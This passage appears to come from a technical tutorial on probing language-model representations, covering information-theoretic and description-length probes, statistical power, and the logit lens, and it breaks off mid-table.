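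Subtracting one baseline number from the whole layer curve can also mislead. In Pythia models, Braun found that the baseline's accuracy varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across layers on a split by date. A curve can therefore rise and fall only because surface features become easier or harder to read at different layers, so the baseline has to be measured at each layer. The baseline also adds noise. When Braun re-estimated it with different splits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution in the significance test. Including this variation raised the p-value of the study's one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

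### The data-processing argument

All of these checks take for granted that a genuine rise in the curve would mean something. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned that. They treat a probe as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

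$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy. It can't be lower than the true conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound. They conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. On this view, choosing probes for their selectivity is a mistake. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, but remembering facts about individual words is part of knowing a language.

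The trouble for layer curves comes from the data-processing inequality, the general rule behind the earlier point that no layer can add information that the previous one lacked. For any function $f$:

$$I(T; f(R)) \leq I(T; R)$$

The residual streams at all positions together never hold more information about the label than the prompt does. If no two prompts give identical activations at any layer, one could in principle reconstruct the prompt from any layer. Every layer then holds the same amount of information about the label, so a rising probe curve can't show that this information is growing.

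The theorem compares a whole sentence with all of its activations, while most probes use a single position, where information can grow from layer to layer. With three equally likely countries, the running example's prompt holds 1.58 bits about the capital. The vector at "is" holds none of this information at layer 0 and gains it when attention brings in information about the country. But mutual information counts any difference between the vectors for France and Italy, however small (Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limits of numerical precision), so the vector would normally hold all 1.58 bits after the first attention layer. A probe score that climbs from layer 2 to layer 14 is therefore measuring something other than mutual information.

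Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues support this. They trained MLP probes to tag parts of speech in 11 languages from the vectors of either multilingual BERT (an early transformer) or fastText (which has one fixed vector per word). If the word can be recovered from its BERT vector, that vector must hold at least as much information about part of speech as the fastText vector. Yet the estimated information was lower for BERT in six languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. The researchers attribute this impossible result to limited training data and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

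### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers followed by a softmax, and ask how well the best member can do:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

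The term $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest possible cross-entropy without any input. For a probe, the estimated usable information is the cross-entropy of guessing by class frequency minus the probe's held-out cross-entropy. If a probe for the three capitals has a cross-entropy of 0.40 bits at some layer, the estimate there is $1.58 - 0.40 = 1.18$ bits.

Computation can increase linearly usable information. Suppose the label is A when two coordinates of an activation have the same sign and B when they don't, with all four sign combinations equally likely. No linear probe can do better than assigning each label a probability of 0.5, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next MLP writes the product of the two coordinates along a new direction, a linear probe can predict the label from the sign of that product. The usable information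 rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no Shannon information but makes the contents much easier to use.

A rising curve of usable information can therefore reflect real computation by the network, but the result depends on the family of probes allowed. If the family is unrestricted, usable information equals mutual information, and the curve in the sign example is flat at 1 bit. A linear probe and an MLP can place the same label at different depths and both be right. Researchers should therefore write "the answer is linearly recoverable from layer 14" instead of "the answer forms at layer 14", and state the kind of probe and its constraints.

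In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) say that the reason for choosing linear probes has to come from outside the theory. One decent reason is that attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the normalised stream by a matrix, so they can also read the directions that a linear probe finds. But an MLP then applies a nonlinear function, so the model can use information that a linear probe can't extract. Establishing whether the model uses what the probe does find requires an intervention.

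Usable information also describes the best predictor in the family, which in general takes unlimited data to find. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, made the amount of data part of the measurement. Their Bayesian mutual information is the advantage a learner gains from the representation after seeing $N$ labelled examples. It can be negative. With very little data, probes trained on BERT's vectors overfitted and did worse than guessing by tag frequency. As $N$ grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches the usable information for that family. Description length, covered in the next section, also accounts for how much data a probe needs.

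In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that any supervised probe still gets the answers during training. They instead fine-tune the model with random rewards, which can't convey which answers are correct, and record how far its accuracy can rise. This avoids the problem, but it changes the model's weights and measures what the whole model could learn to do, so it can't replace a probe at a given layer.

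### Conditional probing

Usable information can be used to measure what a layer adds to a baseline $B$. The usual method is to train one probe on the layer and another on $B$, then subtract the scores. This can mislead if the layer and the baseline contain different information. For example, a layer that encodes the tags of only the ambiguous words would score below a baseline of embeddings, even though it holds exactly the information the embeddings lack.

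Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline to both probes. One probe's input is $B$ joined to the layer's activation, and the other's is $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in cross-entropy estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_\ell \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h_\ell)$$

They applied this to RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer from 2019, with linear probes and the embedding layer as $B$. For coarse part-of-speech tags, their cross-entropies give:

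| Comparison with the embedding layer | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probes, subtracted | 0.219 bits | 0.175 bits | 0.044 bits |
| Conditional probing | 0.226 bits | 0.219 bits | 0.007 bits |

With separate probes, grammatical information seems to fade in the upper layers. Conditioning on the embeddings removes most of that decline, so the upper layers mainly lose information that the embeddings already provide. Conditioning does not change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

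Both methods subtract one imperfect probe's score from another's. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error in this subtraction is the difference between the two probes' fitting errors, so it is small only when both probes fit about equally well. In conditional probing, the probe given the real activation has many more informative inputs and can overfit more, so it is worth tuning each probe's penalty separately.

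### When a probe finds nothing

As the sign example shows, a linear probe may score at chance only because the encoding is nonlinear. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information but low usable information. An MLP probe with its own control task can help check for this. If it clearly beats the linear probe on real labels but not on random ones, nonlinear encoding is the likely explanation.

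If the MLP does no better, the question remains unanswered. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, an MLP scored 0.525 where the linear probe scored 0.560. A well-trained MLP should do at least roughly as well as a linear probe, so a lower score probably comes from how the MLP was fitted, not from the activations. Plotting the score against the number of training examples helps, because a score that is still rising at the full data set means the probe had too little data.

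A signal can also be present in only some of the examples. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analysed probes that detect demographic attributes when only a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts mention one. They assume that the activations of the two groups form Gaussian clusters whose centres are $s$ standard deviations apart, and that texts without a mention fall halfway between them. The best possible AUC is then

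$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\Big) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\Big) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC compares one example from each class, and the three terms cover the cases where both, one or neither of them carries the signal.

A useless probe's AUC on $n$ balanced test examples has a standard deviation of about $\sigma_0 = 1/\sqrt{3n}$. To keep false positives at 5% and still detect a real signal 80% of the time, the expected AUC must exceed 0.5 by about $2.49\,\sigma_0$. Solving for $\alpha$ gives the detectability threshold, the smallest share of examples that must carry the signal:

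| Test examples | AUC needed | Threshold for weak separation ($s = 1$) | Threshold for strong separation ($s = 8.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.644 | 54% | 16% |
| 400 | 0.572 | 26% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.545 | 17% | 4.7% |

With $s = 0.5$ and 100 test examples, no share of texts carrying the signal is enough, because the AUC would be at most 0.638 even if every text carried it.

Hai and Li also give a shortcut, $\alpha^* \approx 2.05 \times 2.49 / (s\sqrt{n})$ at these error rates, which is accurate only for weak signals. The separations they measured in language models were 8.3 or more. At a separation of 8.3 with 100 test examples, the shortcut gives 6% and the full equation gives 16%. A researcher who relied on the shortcut would therefore trust a null result too readily.

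Real analyses need more data than the table suggests. The formula assumes the best possible direction, and a fitted probe will usually have a worse one. Cross-validation also makes the AUC of a useless probe vary more, by 20% to 31% in most of Hai and Li's tests, so they use $1.4\,\sigma_0$ in place of $\sigma_0$. If the whole margin grows by that factor, a probe tested on 100 examples needs an AUC of about 0.70, and the threshold for strong separation rises from 16% to 23%. Treating repeats of the cross-validation with five random seeds as independent produced false positives 22% to 37% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. A more powerful probe doesn't help when few examples carry the signal, because under these assumptions the formula's limit applies to every classifier, linear or not.

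Below the threshold, Hai and Li recommend reporting that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. Low power also affects layer curves where they are close to chance. With 100 test examples, the AUC at a single layer has to reach about 0.60 to differ significantly from chance, but with 1,000 it has to reach only 0.53. If the true curve climbs gradually, the first layer to differ significantly from chance will tend to be earlier with a larger test set, even though the model is the same.

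## Measuring description length with a probe

Accuracy on a fixed data set is also a poor measure of how many examples the probe needed. A probe may learn the label from 200 examples at one layer and need 2,000 at another, but the two probes can have the same accuracy if both are trained on 5,000. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes this difference. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The score is based on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the data and the model itself.

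### Sending the labels

Alice has the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from one layer and a label $y_i$ for each. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Suppose for now that both already have the same classifier $q$. A standard result in compression then gives a code in which each label costs $-\log_2$ of the probability that $q$ assigns to it. The total is

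$$L_q = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q(y_i \mid x_i)$$

plus at most one bit for the whole message. This is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the examples instead of averaged, so training a probe to predict labels is the same as training it to compress them.

A classifier that ignores the activations can give each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$. Encoding the $n$ labels then takes $n \log_2 K$ bits, and this uniform code is the usual reference. When the classes are unbalanced, a code can be much shorter without using the activations. If 90% of 1,000 labels are "true", a code based only on class frequencies takes 469 bits, compared with 1,000 for the uniform code. The class-frequency code, which takes $nH(Y)$ bits, is the fairer reference for such data.

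No code can beat the true conditional entropy on average, which limits the saving:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \geq n\,H(Y \mid X) \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,H(Y) - \mathbb{E}[L] \leq n\,I(X;Y)$$

The mutual information between activations and labels limits how many bits per label a code can save, on average, by using the activations. How close a code comes to that limit depends on how hard it is to learn the relation between activations and labels, so codelength can fall from layer to layer even if the mutual information stays the same.

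Bob still doesn't have Alice's trained probe, and sending it directly would take far more bits than it saves. A two-class linear probe on a residual stream of width 4,096 has 4,097 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take about 131,000 bits to send, while the probe can save at most 1,000 bits on 1,000 labels. Voita and Titov use two codes that avoid sending the parameters directly.

### The online code

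The online code (also called the prequential code) never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed, and then proceed as follows:

1. Shuffle the examples and cut them into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.
2. Send the first block with the uniform code, at a cost of $t_1 \log_2 K$ bits.
3. Train a fresh probe on all the labels sent so far. Bob has these labels too, so he gets exactly the same probe.
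4. Use this probe to send the next block, and add its log loss on that block to the total.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

With $q_s$ for the probe trained on the first $t_s$ examples, the codelength is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 q_s(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In practice, the researcher fits the probes and adds up the losses without transmitting anything. Each loss comes from labels the probe hasn't seen, so the researcher doesn't need a separate test set. Since Bob has all the activations from the start, the researcher can also standardise them with means from the whole data set.

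Suppose the data are 1,000 statements about capitals, half of them true, split into blocks that end at statements 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The table gives invented results, in bits, for two layers.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has seen | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 (uniform code) | 100 × 1.0 = 100 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 |
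| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.2 = 120 | 600 × 0.2 = 120 |
| Total | | 330 | 430 |

Both probes end with a loss of 0.2 bits per label, so an ordinary comparison after training on 400 examples would show no difference between the layers. The extra 100 bits for layer B come from the middle blocks, where its probe's loss is higher after the same number of examples. This justifies the claim that the label is easier to learn from layer A, but it doesn't establish that the model computes the answer there.

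Papers normalise the total in different ways. Voita and Titov divide the length of the uniform code by the codelength and call the result compression, which is 3.0 for layer A and 2.3 for layer B. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, use the inverse (0.33 and 0.43), where lower is better.

Voita and Titov split the total into a part for the data and a part for the probe. The data part is the final probe's log loss on all the labels it was trained on, and the probe part is the rest. If that loss is 150 bits at both layers, the probe part is 180 bits for layer A and 280 for layer B.

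*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows when this reading is justified. It proves that, on average over data sets, the remainder is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces. The proof assumes that the network fits its training labels closely and that its weights don't almost uniquely identify those labels. There is no direct way to check this for a realistic network. In tests on image classifiers, three badly underfitted networks had a negative remainder, which can't be a description length. A linear probe with a strong penalty can also underfit, so the split is least reliable at layers where the probe does badly.

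### The variational code

The variational code does send the weights, but only as precisely as the labels require. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's weights. Training then produces a distribution $\beta$ over weights in place of a single set, by minimising

$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

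The KL term is the cost of the weights, and the other term is the expected cost of the labels.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training leaves that distribution unchanged, the weight takes 0 bits to send. If training changes the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits, and with a standard deviation of 0.01 it takes 6.6 bits. A probe that still works when its weights are only roughly right therefore takes few bits to send.

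The argument for counting only the KL divergence is known as bits-back coding. Alice uses random bits to draw the weights from $\beta$. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can work out which random bits she used, so those bits can carry another message and don't count towards the description length.

For most layer curves, the online code is the better choice because it needs only an ordinary probe and a loop over blocks. The variational code requires probabilistic weights and longer training (Voita and Titov used 200 epochs), but it doesn't depend on a block schedule, and it can show how large a probe is needed to predict the label. Voita and Titov used a prior that favors removing whole neurons during training, so each run also produced a pruned probe.

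### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, with 950,028 training labels. The model was again ELMo, so the numbers are history as far as language models go, but they remain the standard demonstration of the method. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Each cell gives the result for real tags and then for the control task's random tags:

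| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kbits) | Variational code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take 302 kbits to send and the real ones only 173. The accuracy result has a good explanation, so Voita and Titov seem too harsh in describing it as wrong. Layer 0 encodes the word but not the rest of the sentence. The word alone determines a random tag, but the real tag of a word like "love" also depends on the sentence, so with enough data a probe can do better on the random tags. The random tags take more bits to send because the probe has to learn them one word at a time, while real tags follow patterns that many words share.

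Part of the gap comes from the control task itself. Blier and Ollivier show, by counting the possible short messages, that no code can reliably compress uniformly random labels. By the same reasoning, the control task has a minimum average code length, because nothing predicts a word's random tag before the word first appears. With 40,000 distinct words and 4 bits of entropy per tag, for example, the control labels would need about 160 kbits on average at any layer. A longer code for the control task is therefore weak evidence that a layer encodes grammar. The change between layers is more informative. From layer 0 to layer 1, the code for real tags shrinks by almost half, while the control code grows by 70%.

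The pruned probes show the same contrast. At layer 0, training kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. At layer 2, it kept 75 and 41 for the real tags, and 308 and 481 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to pick a probe size by hand to separate the two tasks, whereas here training determines the size.

Voita and Titov then repeated the comparison with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten settings. The online code at that layer stayed between 163 and 173 kbits for the real tags, but ranged from 275 to 438 kbits for the random tags. With every probe, the code for the real tags was shortest at layer 1, followed by layer 2 and then layer 0. The difference between the two codes depends heavily on the probe, so it is a poor substitute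 for selectivity. None of the ten probes was linear, so the experiment shows that the code for the real tags is stable only across MLPs.

Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The layers' codelengths stayed well apart across five seeds, but it's not clear how much of this stability comes from measuring codelength in particular. Codelength adds up log losses, which change whenever the probe's confidence changes, while accuracy changes only when the probe's top answer does. Average log loss on held-out data would be a fairer comparison, and it might also have separated the layers.

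In a further experiment Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights above them. They used seven tasks from a different collection of data. These are the online codelengths, in kbits, for four of them:

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1, random weights | Layer 1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
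| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For part of speech, accuracy at layer 1 was 95.7% with random weights and 97.8% with trained ones. Voita and Titov argue that codelength shows the benefit of training far more clearly, since the code for the random layer is 53% longer. But the error rates, 4.3% and 2.2%, also differ by a factor of almost two, so much of the apparent contrast between the two measures on this task comes from reporting accuracy instead of error. Phrase type is a better example of what context adds, because trained layers halve the code length compared with plain embeddings, while random layers barely shorten it.

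The two codes mostly agree. For coreference at layer 2, however, the variational code is longer for the trained model than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kbits), while the online code is shorter (55 against 65 kbits). The codes also rank layers 1 and 2 differently for named entities and for classifying relations between nouns, so a difference of a few per cent between neighbouring layers isn't enough to establish where a curve peaks.

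### Dependence on the size of the data set

The most serious objection to MDL probing is that its ranking of layers can change with the number of labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raised it in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, where they plot a probe's held-out loss against the number of training examples. Ordinary probing measures the loss at one point on this curve, and the online code measures the area under the curve from zero to $n$. If two layers' curves cross, both scores can favour one layer for small $n$ and the other for large $n$.

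On the ELMo part-of-speech task, the code for layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1 with 461 labels, but layer 1 had the shorter code, by 43%, with 474,838 labels. The layer 0 embeddings let the probe learn common words quickly, but they lack the context it needs to reduce the loss further.

Even when the curves don't cross, compression depends on $n$. If layers A and B from the worked example had 9,000 more labels at 0.2 bits each, both totals would grow by 1,800 bits, to 2,130 and 2,230. The gap would still be 100 bits, but the compression scores would go from 3.0 and 2.3 to 4.7 and 4.5, and the layers would look almost the same. Compression scores from data sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even though normalising removes the most obvious effect of size.

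Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ in advance and count only the loss above it. Writing $L(i)$ for the expected held-out loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples, they define the surplus description length as

$$\mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\ L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ bits, the four blocks give $80 + 30 + 20 + 0 = 130$ bits for layer A and $80 + 70 + 80 + 0 = 230$ for layer B. More labels at a loss of 0.2 would add nothing to either total. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, neither probe reaches the target within 1,000 labels, so the sums (230 and 330 bits) are only lower bounds. A simpler alternative is the $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, the number of examples a probe needs to reach the target. Of the sizes tried, the smallest that reaches a target of 0.3 bits is 200 examples for layer A and 400 for layer B.

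On the ELMo task with 461 labels, Whitney and colleagues could report only lower bounds for all three layers, which correctly showed that the data set was too small to rank them. With the full data, layer 1's surplus was less than half of layer 2's, and layer 0 never reached the target.

The drawback is that someone has to choose $\varepsilon$. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below the lowest loss that the label noise allows, the sum grows without limit as labels are added. For a layer curve, every layer needs the same $\varepsilon$ and the same probe. Plotting the loss of each block against the number of labels avoids having to choose $\varepsilon$ and shows whether the curves cross. Pimentel and Cotterell also plot learning curves for their Bayesian measure.

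*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a related quantity for fine-tuning, also based on the online code, and shows that it converges to the surplus description length as the amount of data grows. The paper aims to distinguish fine-tuning that draws out an ability the model mostly had already, which should take few bits, from fine-tuning that teaches a new one.

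### Blocks, order and early overfitting

The block schedule also affects the total, because each probe is used to encode labels until the end of its block, even though a retrained probe would need fewer bits. If the worked example skipped the cut at 200, the probe trained on 100 labels would be used to encode labels 101 to 400. With the same number of bits per label as before, layer A's total would rise from 330 to 370 bits and layer B's from 430 to 490. Codelengths from different schedules therefore can't be compared on the same plot.

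Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the data, and each later block ended roughly twice as far into the data as the one before, with the last block covering the second half. That schedule doesn't suit small data sets, because with 1,000 labels the first probe would train on a single example. For two balanced classes, a first block of 50 to 100 labels is more sensible, and doubling from there keeps the number of blocks low.

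Whitney and colleagues point out that on small data sets, the length of the online code can vary a lot with the order of the examples. Averaging the totals over several random orders reduces this variation. Using the same orders at every layer allows layers to be compared order by order, which removes much of the noise. Paraphrases of one question should stay in the same block, just as they should stay on one side of an ordinary train-test split, or the code will be too short.

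The first few probes can need more bits than the uniform code. With 100 labels and thousands of coordinates, a lightly penalised logistic regression overfits and makes confident mistakes. Each label to which it gives a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6 bits to encode, compared with 1 bit under the uniform code. Blier and Ollivier saw this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. One large network did worse than the uniform code on roughly the first 1,000 labels, and its running total took 5,000 labels to recover. When they allowed the code to switch between models from block to block, the best total fell from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits.

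For a probe, it's usually enough to choose the penalty again for each block, by cross-validation on the labels already sent. Bob can repeat that search, so it adds no bits. If the researcher instead tries five penalties and keeps the one with the lowest total, Alice has to tell Bob which one, which adds $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits.

The counting argument about random labels also gives a rough significance test. If the labels were independent coin flips, the chance of any given code beating the uniform code by more than $\delta + 1$ bits would be at most $2^{-\delta}$. The chance of saving more than 11 bits would therefore be below 1 in 1,000 at a single layer, and below about 2.4% at the best of 24 layers. This tests only whether the activations predict the label at all, so it is still necessary to compare the codelength with that of the text-only baseline.

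### Loose bounds and the cost of retraining

Blier and Ollivier found that variational codes can be much longer than necessary. On CIFAR-10, the uniform code took 166 kbits, their best variational code 89.0 kbits and their best online code 45.3 kbits. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the variational code was more than five times as long as the online one. A variational code is always longer than the ideal Bayesian code for the same prior, unless $\beta$ matches the true posterior exactly. If the match is worse at some layers than at others, the curve will partly reflect the quality of the approximation.

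Voita and Titov did not have this problem when probing ELMo for part-of-speech tags, where the variational code was slightly shorter than the online code at every layer. They suggest that the earlier result may come from the specific variational method used. Computing both codes at two or three layers is a quick check. If the variational code is much longer than the online code, it shouldn't be used for the whole curve.

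Voita and Titov's schedule trains ten probes per layer, on 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 50% of the data. These fractions add up to almost exactly 100%, so for the same number of epochs, training all ten probes takes about as much computation as training one on the full dataset. Repeating the procedure for 24 layers and ten random orders means 2,400 fits, which is practical for logistic regression on a few thousand examples but slow for MLPs on a million.

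### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use the method in place of accuracy. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses MDL probes to study gender information in language models, on the grounds that the results of traditional probes depend heavily on hyperparameters. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the online code to phonological features and reports compression to compare languages with different sets of sounds. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) probes the importance scores that explanation methods give to parts of the input, instead of activations.

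Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) report both accuracy and codelength in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, though for a model that forecasts time series. They fed sine waves to a small version of Amazon's Chronos-Bolt and trained probes to tell higher frequencies from lower ones, using seven cutoff frequencies. To avoid retraining from scratch, they kept updating a single probe and mixed older examples into each update. Their score, space saving, is 1 minus the ratio of the codelength to the length of the uniform code.

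Space saving was close to 1 and accuracy was nearly perfect after each of the four decoder blocks. At the output layer both scores fell, mainly for low frequencies, and accuracy ranged from 86% to 99.5% across the seven tasks. The two measures followed the same pattern, so codelength wouldn't have changed the conclusion here. When accuracy is near its maximum at most layers, either measure can show little difference between them.

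Pagani and colleagues also use a less demanding control task than Hewitt and Liang's. They gave the examples uniformly random labels, and the probes needed at least as many bits as the uniform code. They take this as confirmation that the probes are selective, but even a probe that could memorise many labels would pass, because no method can reliably compress such labels and the online code scores each label before the probe has trained on it. Assigning random labels to something that recurs in the data, such as a word or a frequency, would test selectivity.

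The ELMo and Chronos results don't settle whether codelength ranks the layers of a current language model more reliably than accuracy or average log loss. Anyone who runs the online code can check this on their own data with almost no extra work, because each block also yields an accuracy and an average loss. If all three measures rank the layers the same way, the simpler scores are enough for choosing a layer. If they don't, comparing the losses block by block will show whether the layers differ in how fast the probe learns or in how well it eventually performs.

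## Reading intermediate predictions with the logit lens

The logit lens takes the part of the model that turns the last layer's vector into token probabilities and applies it at every layer. Each layer then gives a distribution over the whole vocabulary, which a researcher can compare directly with the model's final output. The method needs no labels or extra training, whereas probes need both and their scores depend on them.

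### The procedure

The steps for one layer and one position are:

1. Record $h_\ell$, the residual stream after layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation exactly once, including its learned gain and any offset.
3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a logit for every token.
4. Apply the softmax.

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output computation, so $q_L$ must match the model's output distribution $p$. Checking this on every prompt catches most coding errors, such as forgetting the cap that some models put on their logits. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. Both distributions should come from the same run of the model, because probabilities can change between runs. In Rana's study, which used a 16-bit number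 format, evaluating the same prompt in different batches changed its next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003 and by as much as 0.18.

The lens also works partway through a layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, applies it to the stream both before the attention heads and before the MLP. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) describes a toolkit for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 that captures four vectors per layer, one of which is the MLP's output alone. Decoding that output shows which tokens the MLP promotes, but the result isn't an intermediate prediction because it leaves out everything else in the stream.

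### Omitted and doubled normalisation

Some descriptions of the lens leave out the normalisation. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe the lens as applying the unembedding matrix to intermediate activations. If the last vector in the running example has a root mean square of 5 and the gain is 1, leaving out the normalisation makes every logit five times too large. The lens then gives Paris a probability of 0.9998 instead of 0.80, and the KL divergence at the last layer is 1.93 bits instead of 0.

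The opposite mistake is to normalise twice, which is easy to do with libraries that already normalise the last vector they return. In *Last layer hidden state*, a user of Hugging Face's forum asks whether GPT-2's last stored vector comes from before or after normalisation. With RMSNorm, a second pass changes nothing if every gain is 1, but real gains differ between coordinates, and the second pass applies them again. With a gain of (1, 3), the vector (7, 1) becomes (1.4, 0.6) after one pass and (1.30, 1.67) after two. If one token's logit is the first coordinate and another's is the second, the second pass reverses their order.

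Rana made this mistake at the last layer in the first version of the paper and reran all the experiments after correcting it and several other errors. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* avoids it by normalising a vector only if it isn't already the output of a normalisation layer.

The last-layer check can miss an omitted normalisation. If the library has already normalised the last vector and the researcher's code normalises nothing, the last layer's prediction will match the model's output while the predictions from every other layer are wrong. It is safer to record the last vector just before the final normalisation and treat it like all the others.

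### Quantities to plot

The usual display is a heatmap of layers against token positions. As *PatchLens* (2026) describes it, each cell holds the top token and one number. For a single position, five quantities are worth plotting against depth:

- Target probability is $q_\ell(y)$ for a chosen token $y$. The target can be the correct answer or the model's own final choice. Tokenisers often have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a leading space, so tracking the wrong one can produce a flat curve.
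- Rank is 1 plus the number of tokens with a higher logit. It can show progress while the probability is still close to zero. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 12-layer model that reads "A B C A B", where C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer.
- Entropy is $H(q_\ell)$, computed from the lens distribution alone.
- Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts on which the lens and the final output have the same top token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, report the complement, which they call the decision flip rate.
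- KL divergence from the final distribution, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)$, compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary.

KL divergence and top-1 agreement can give conflicting results. If two tokens have final probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the lens swaps them, the top token is wrong but the divergence is only 0.001 bits. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which studies protein models, therefore reports both KL divergence and the overlap between the two distributions' top $k$ tokens.

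### The KL curve in the running example

Suppose the lens gives the following distributions for "The capital of France is". The last two columns are in bits, as is the entropy.

| Layer | Paris | London | Rome | Rank of Paris | Entropy | KL(final ‖ lens) | KL(lens ‖ final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | tied | 1.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
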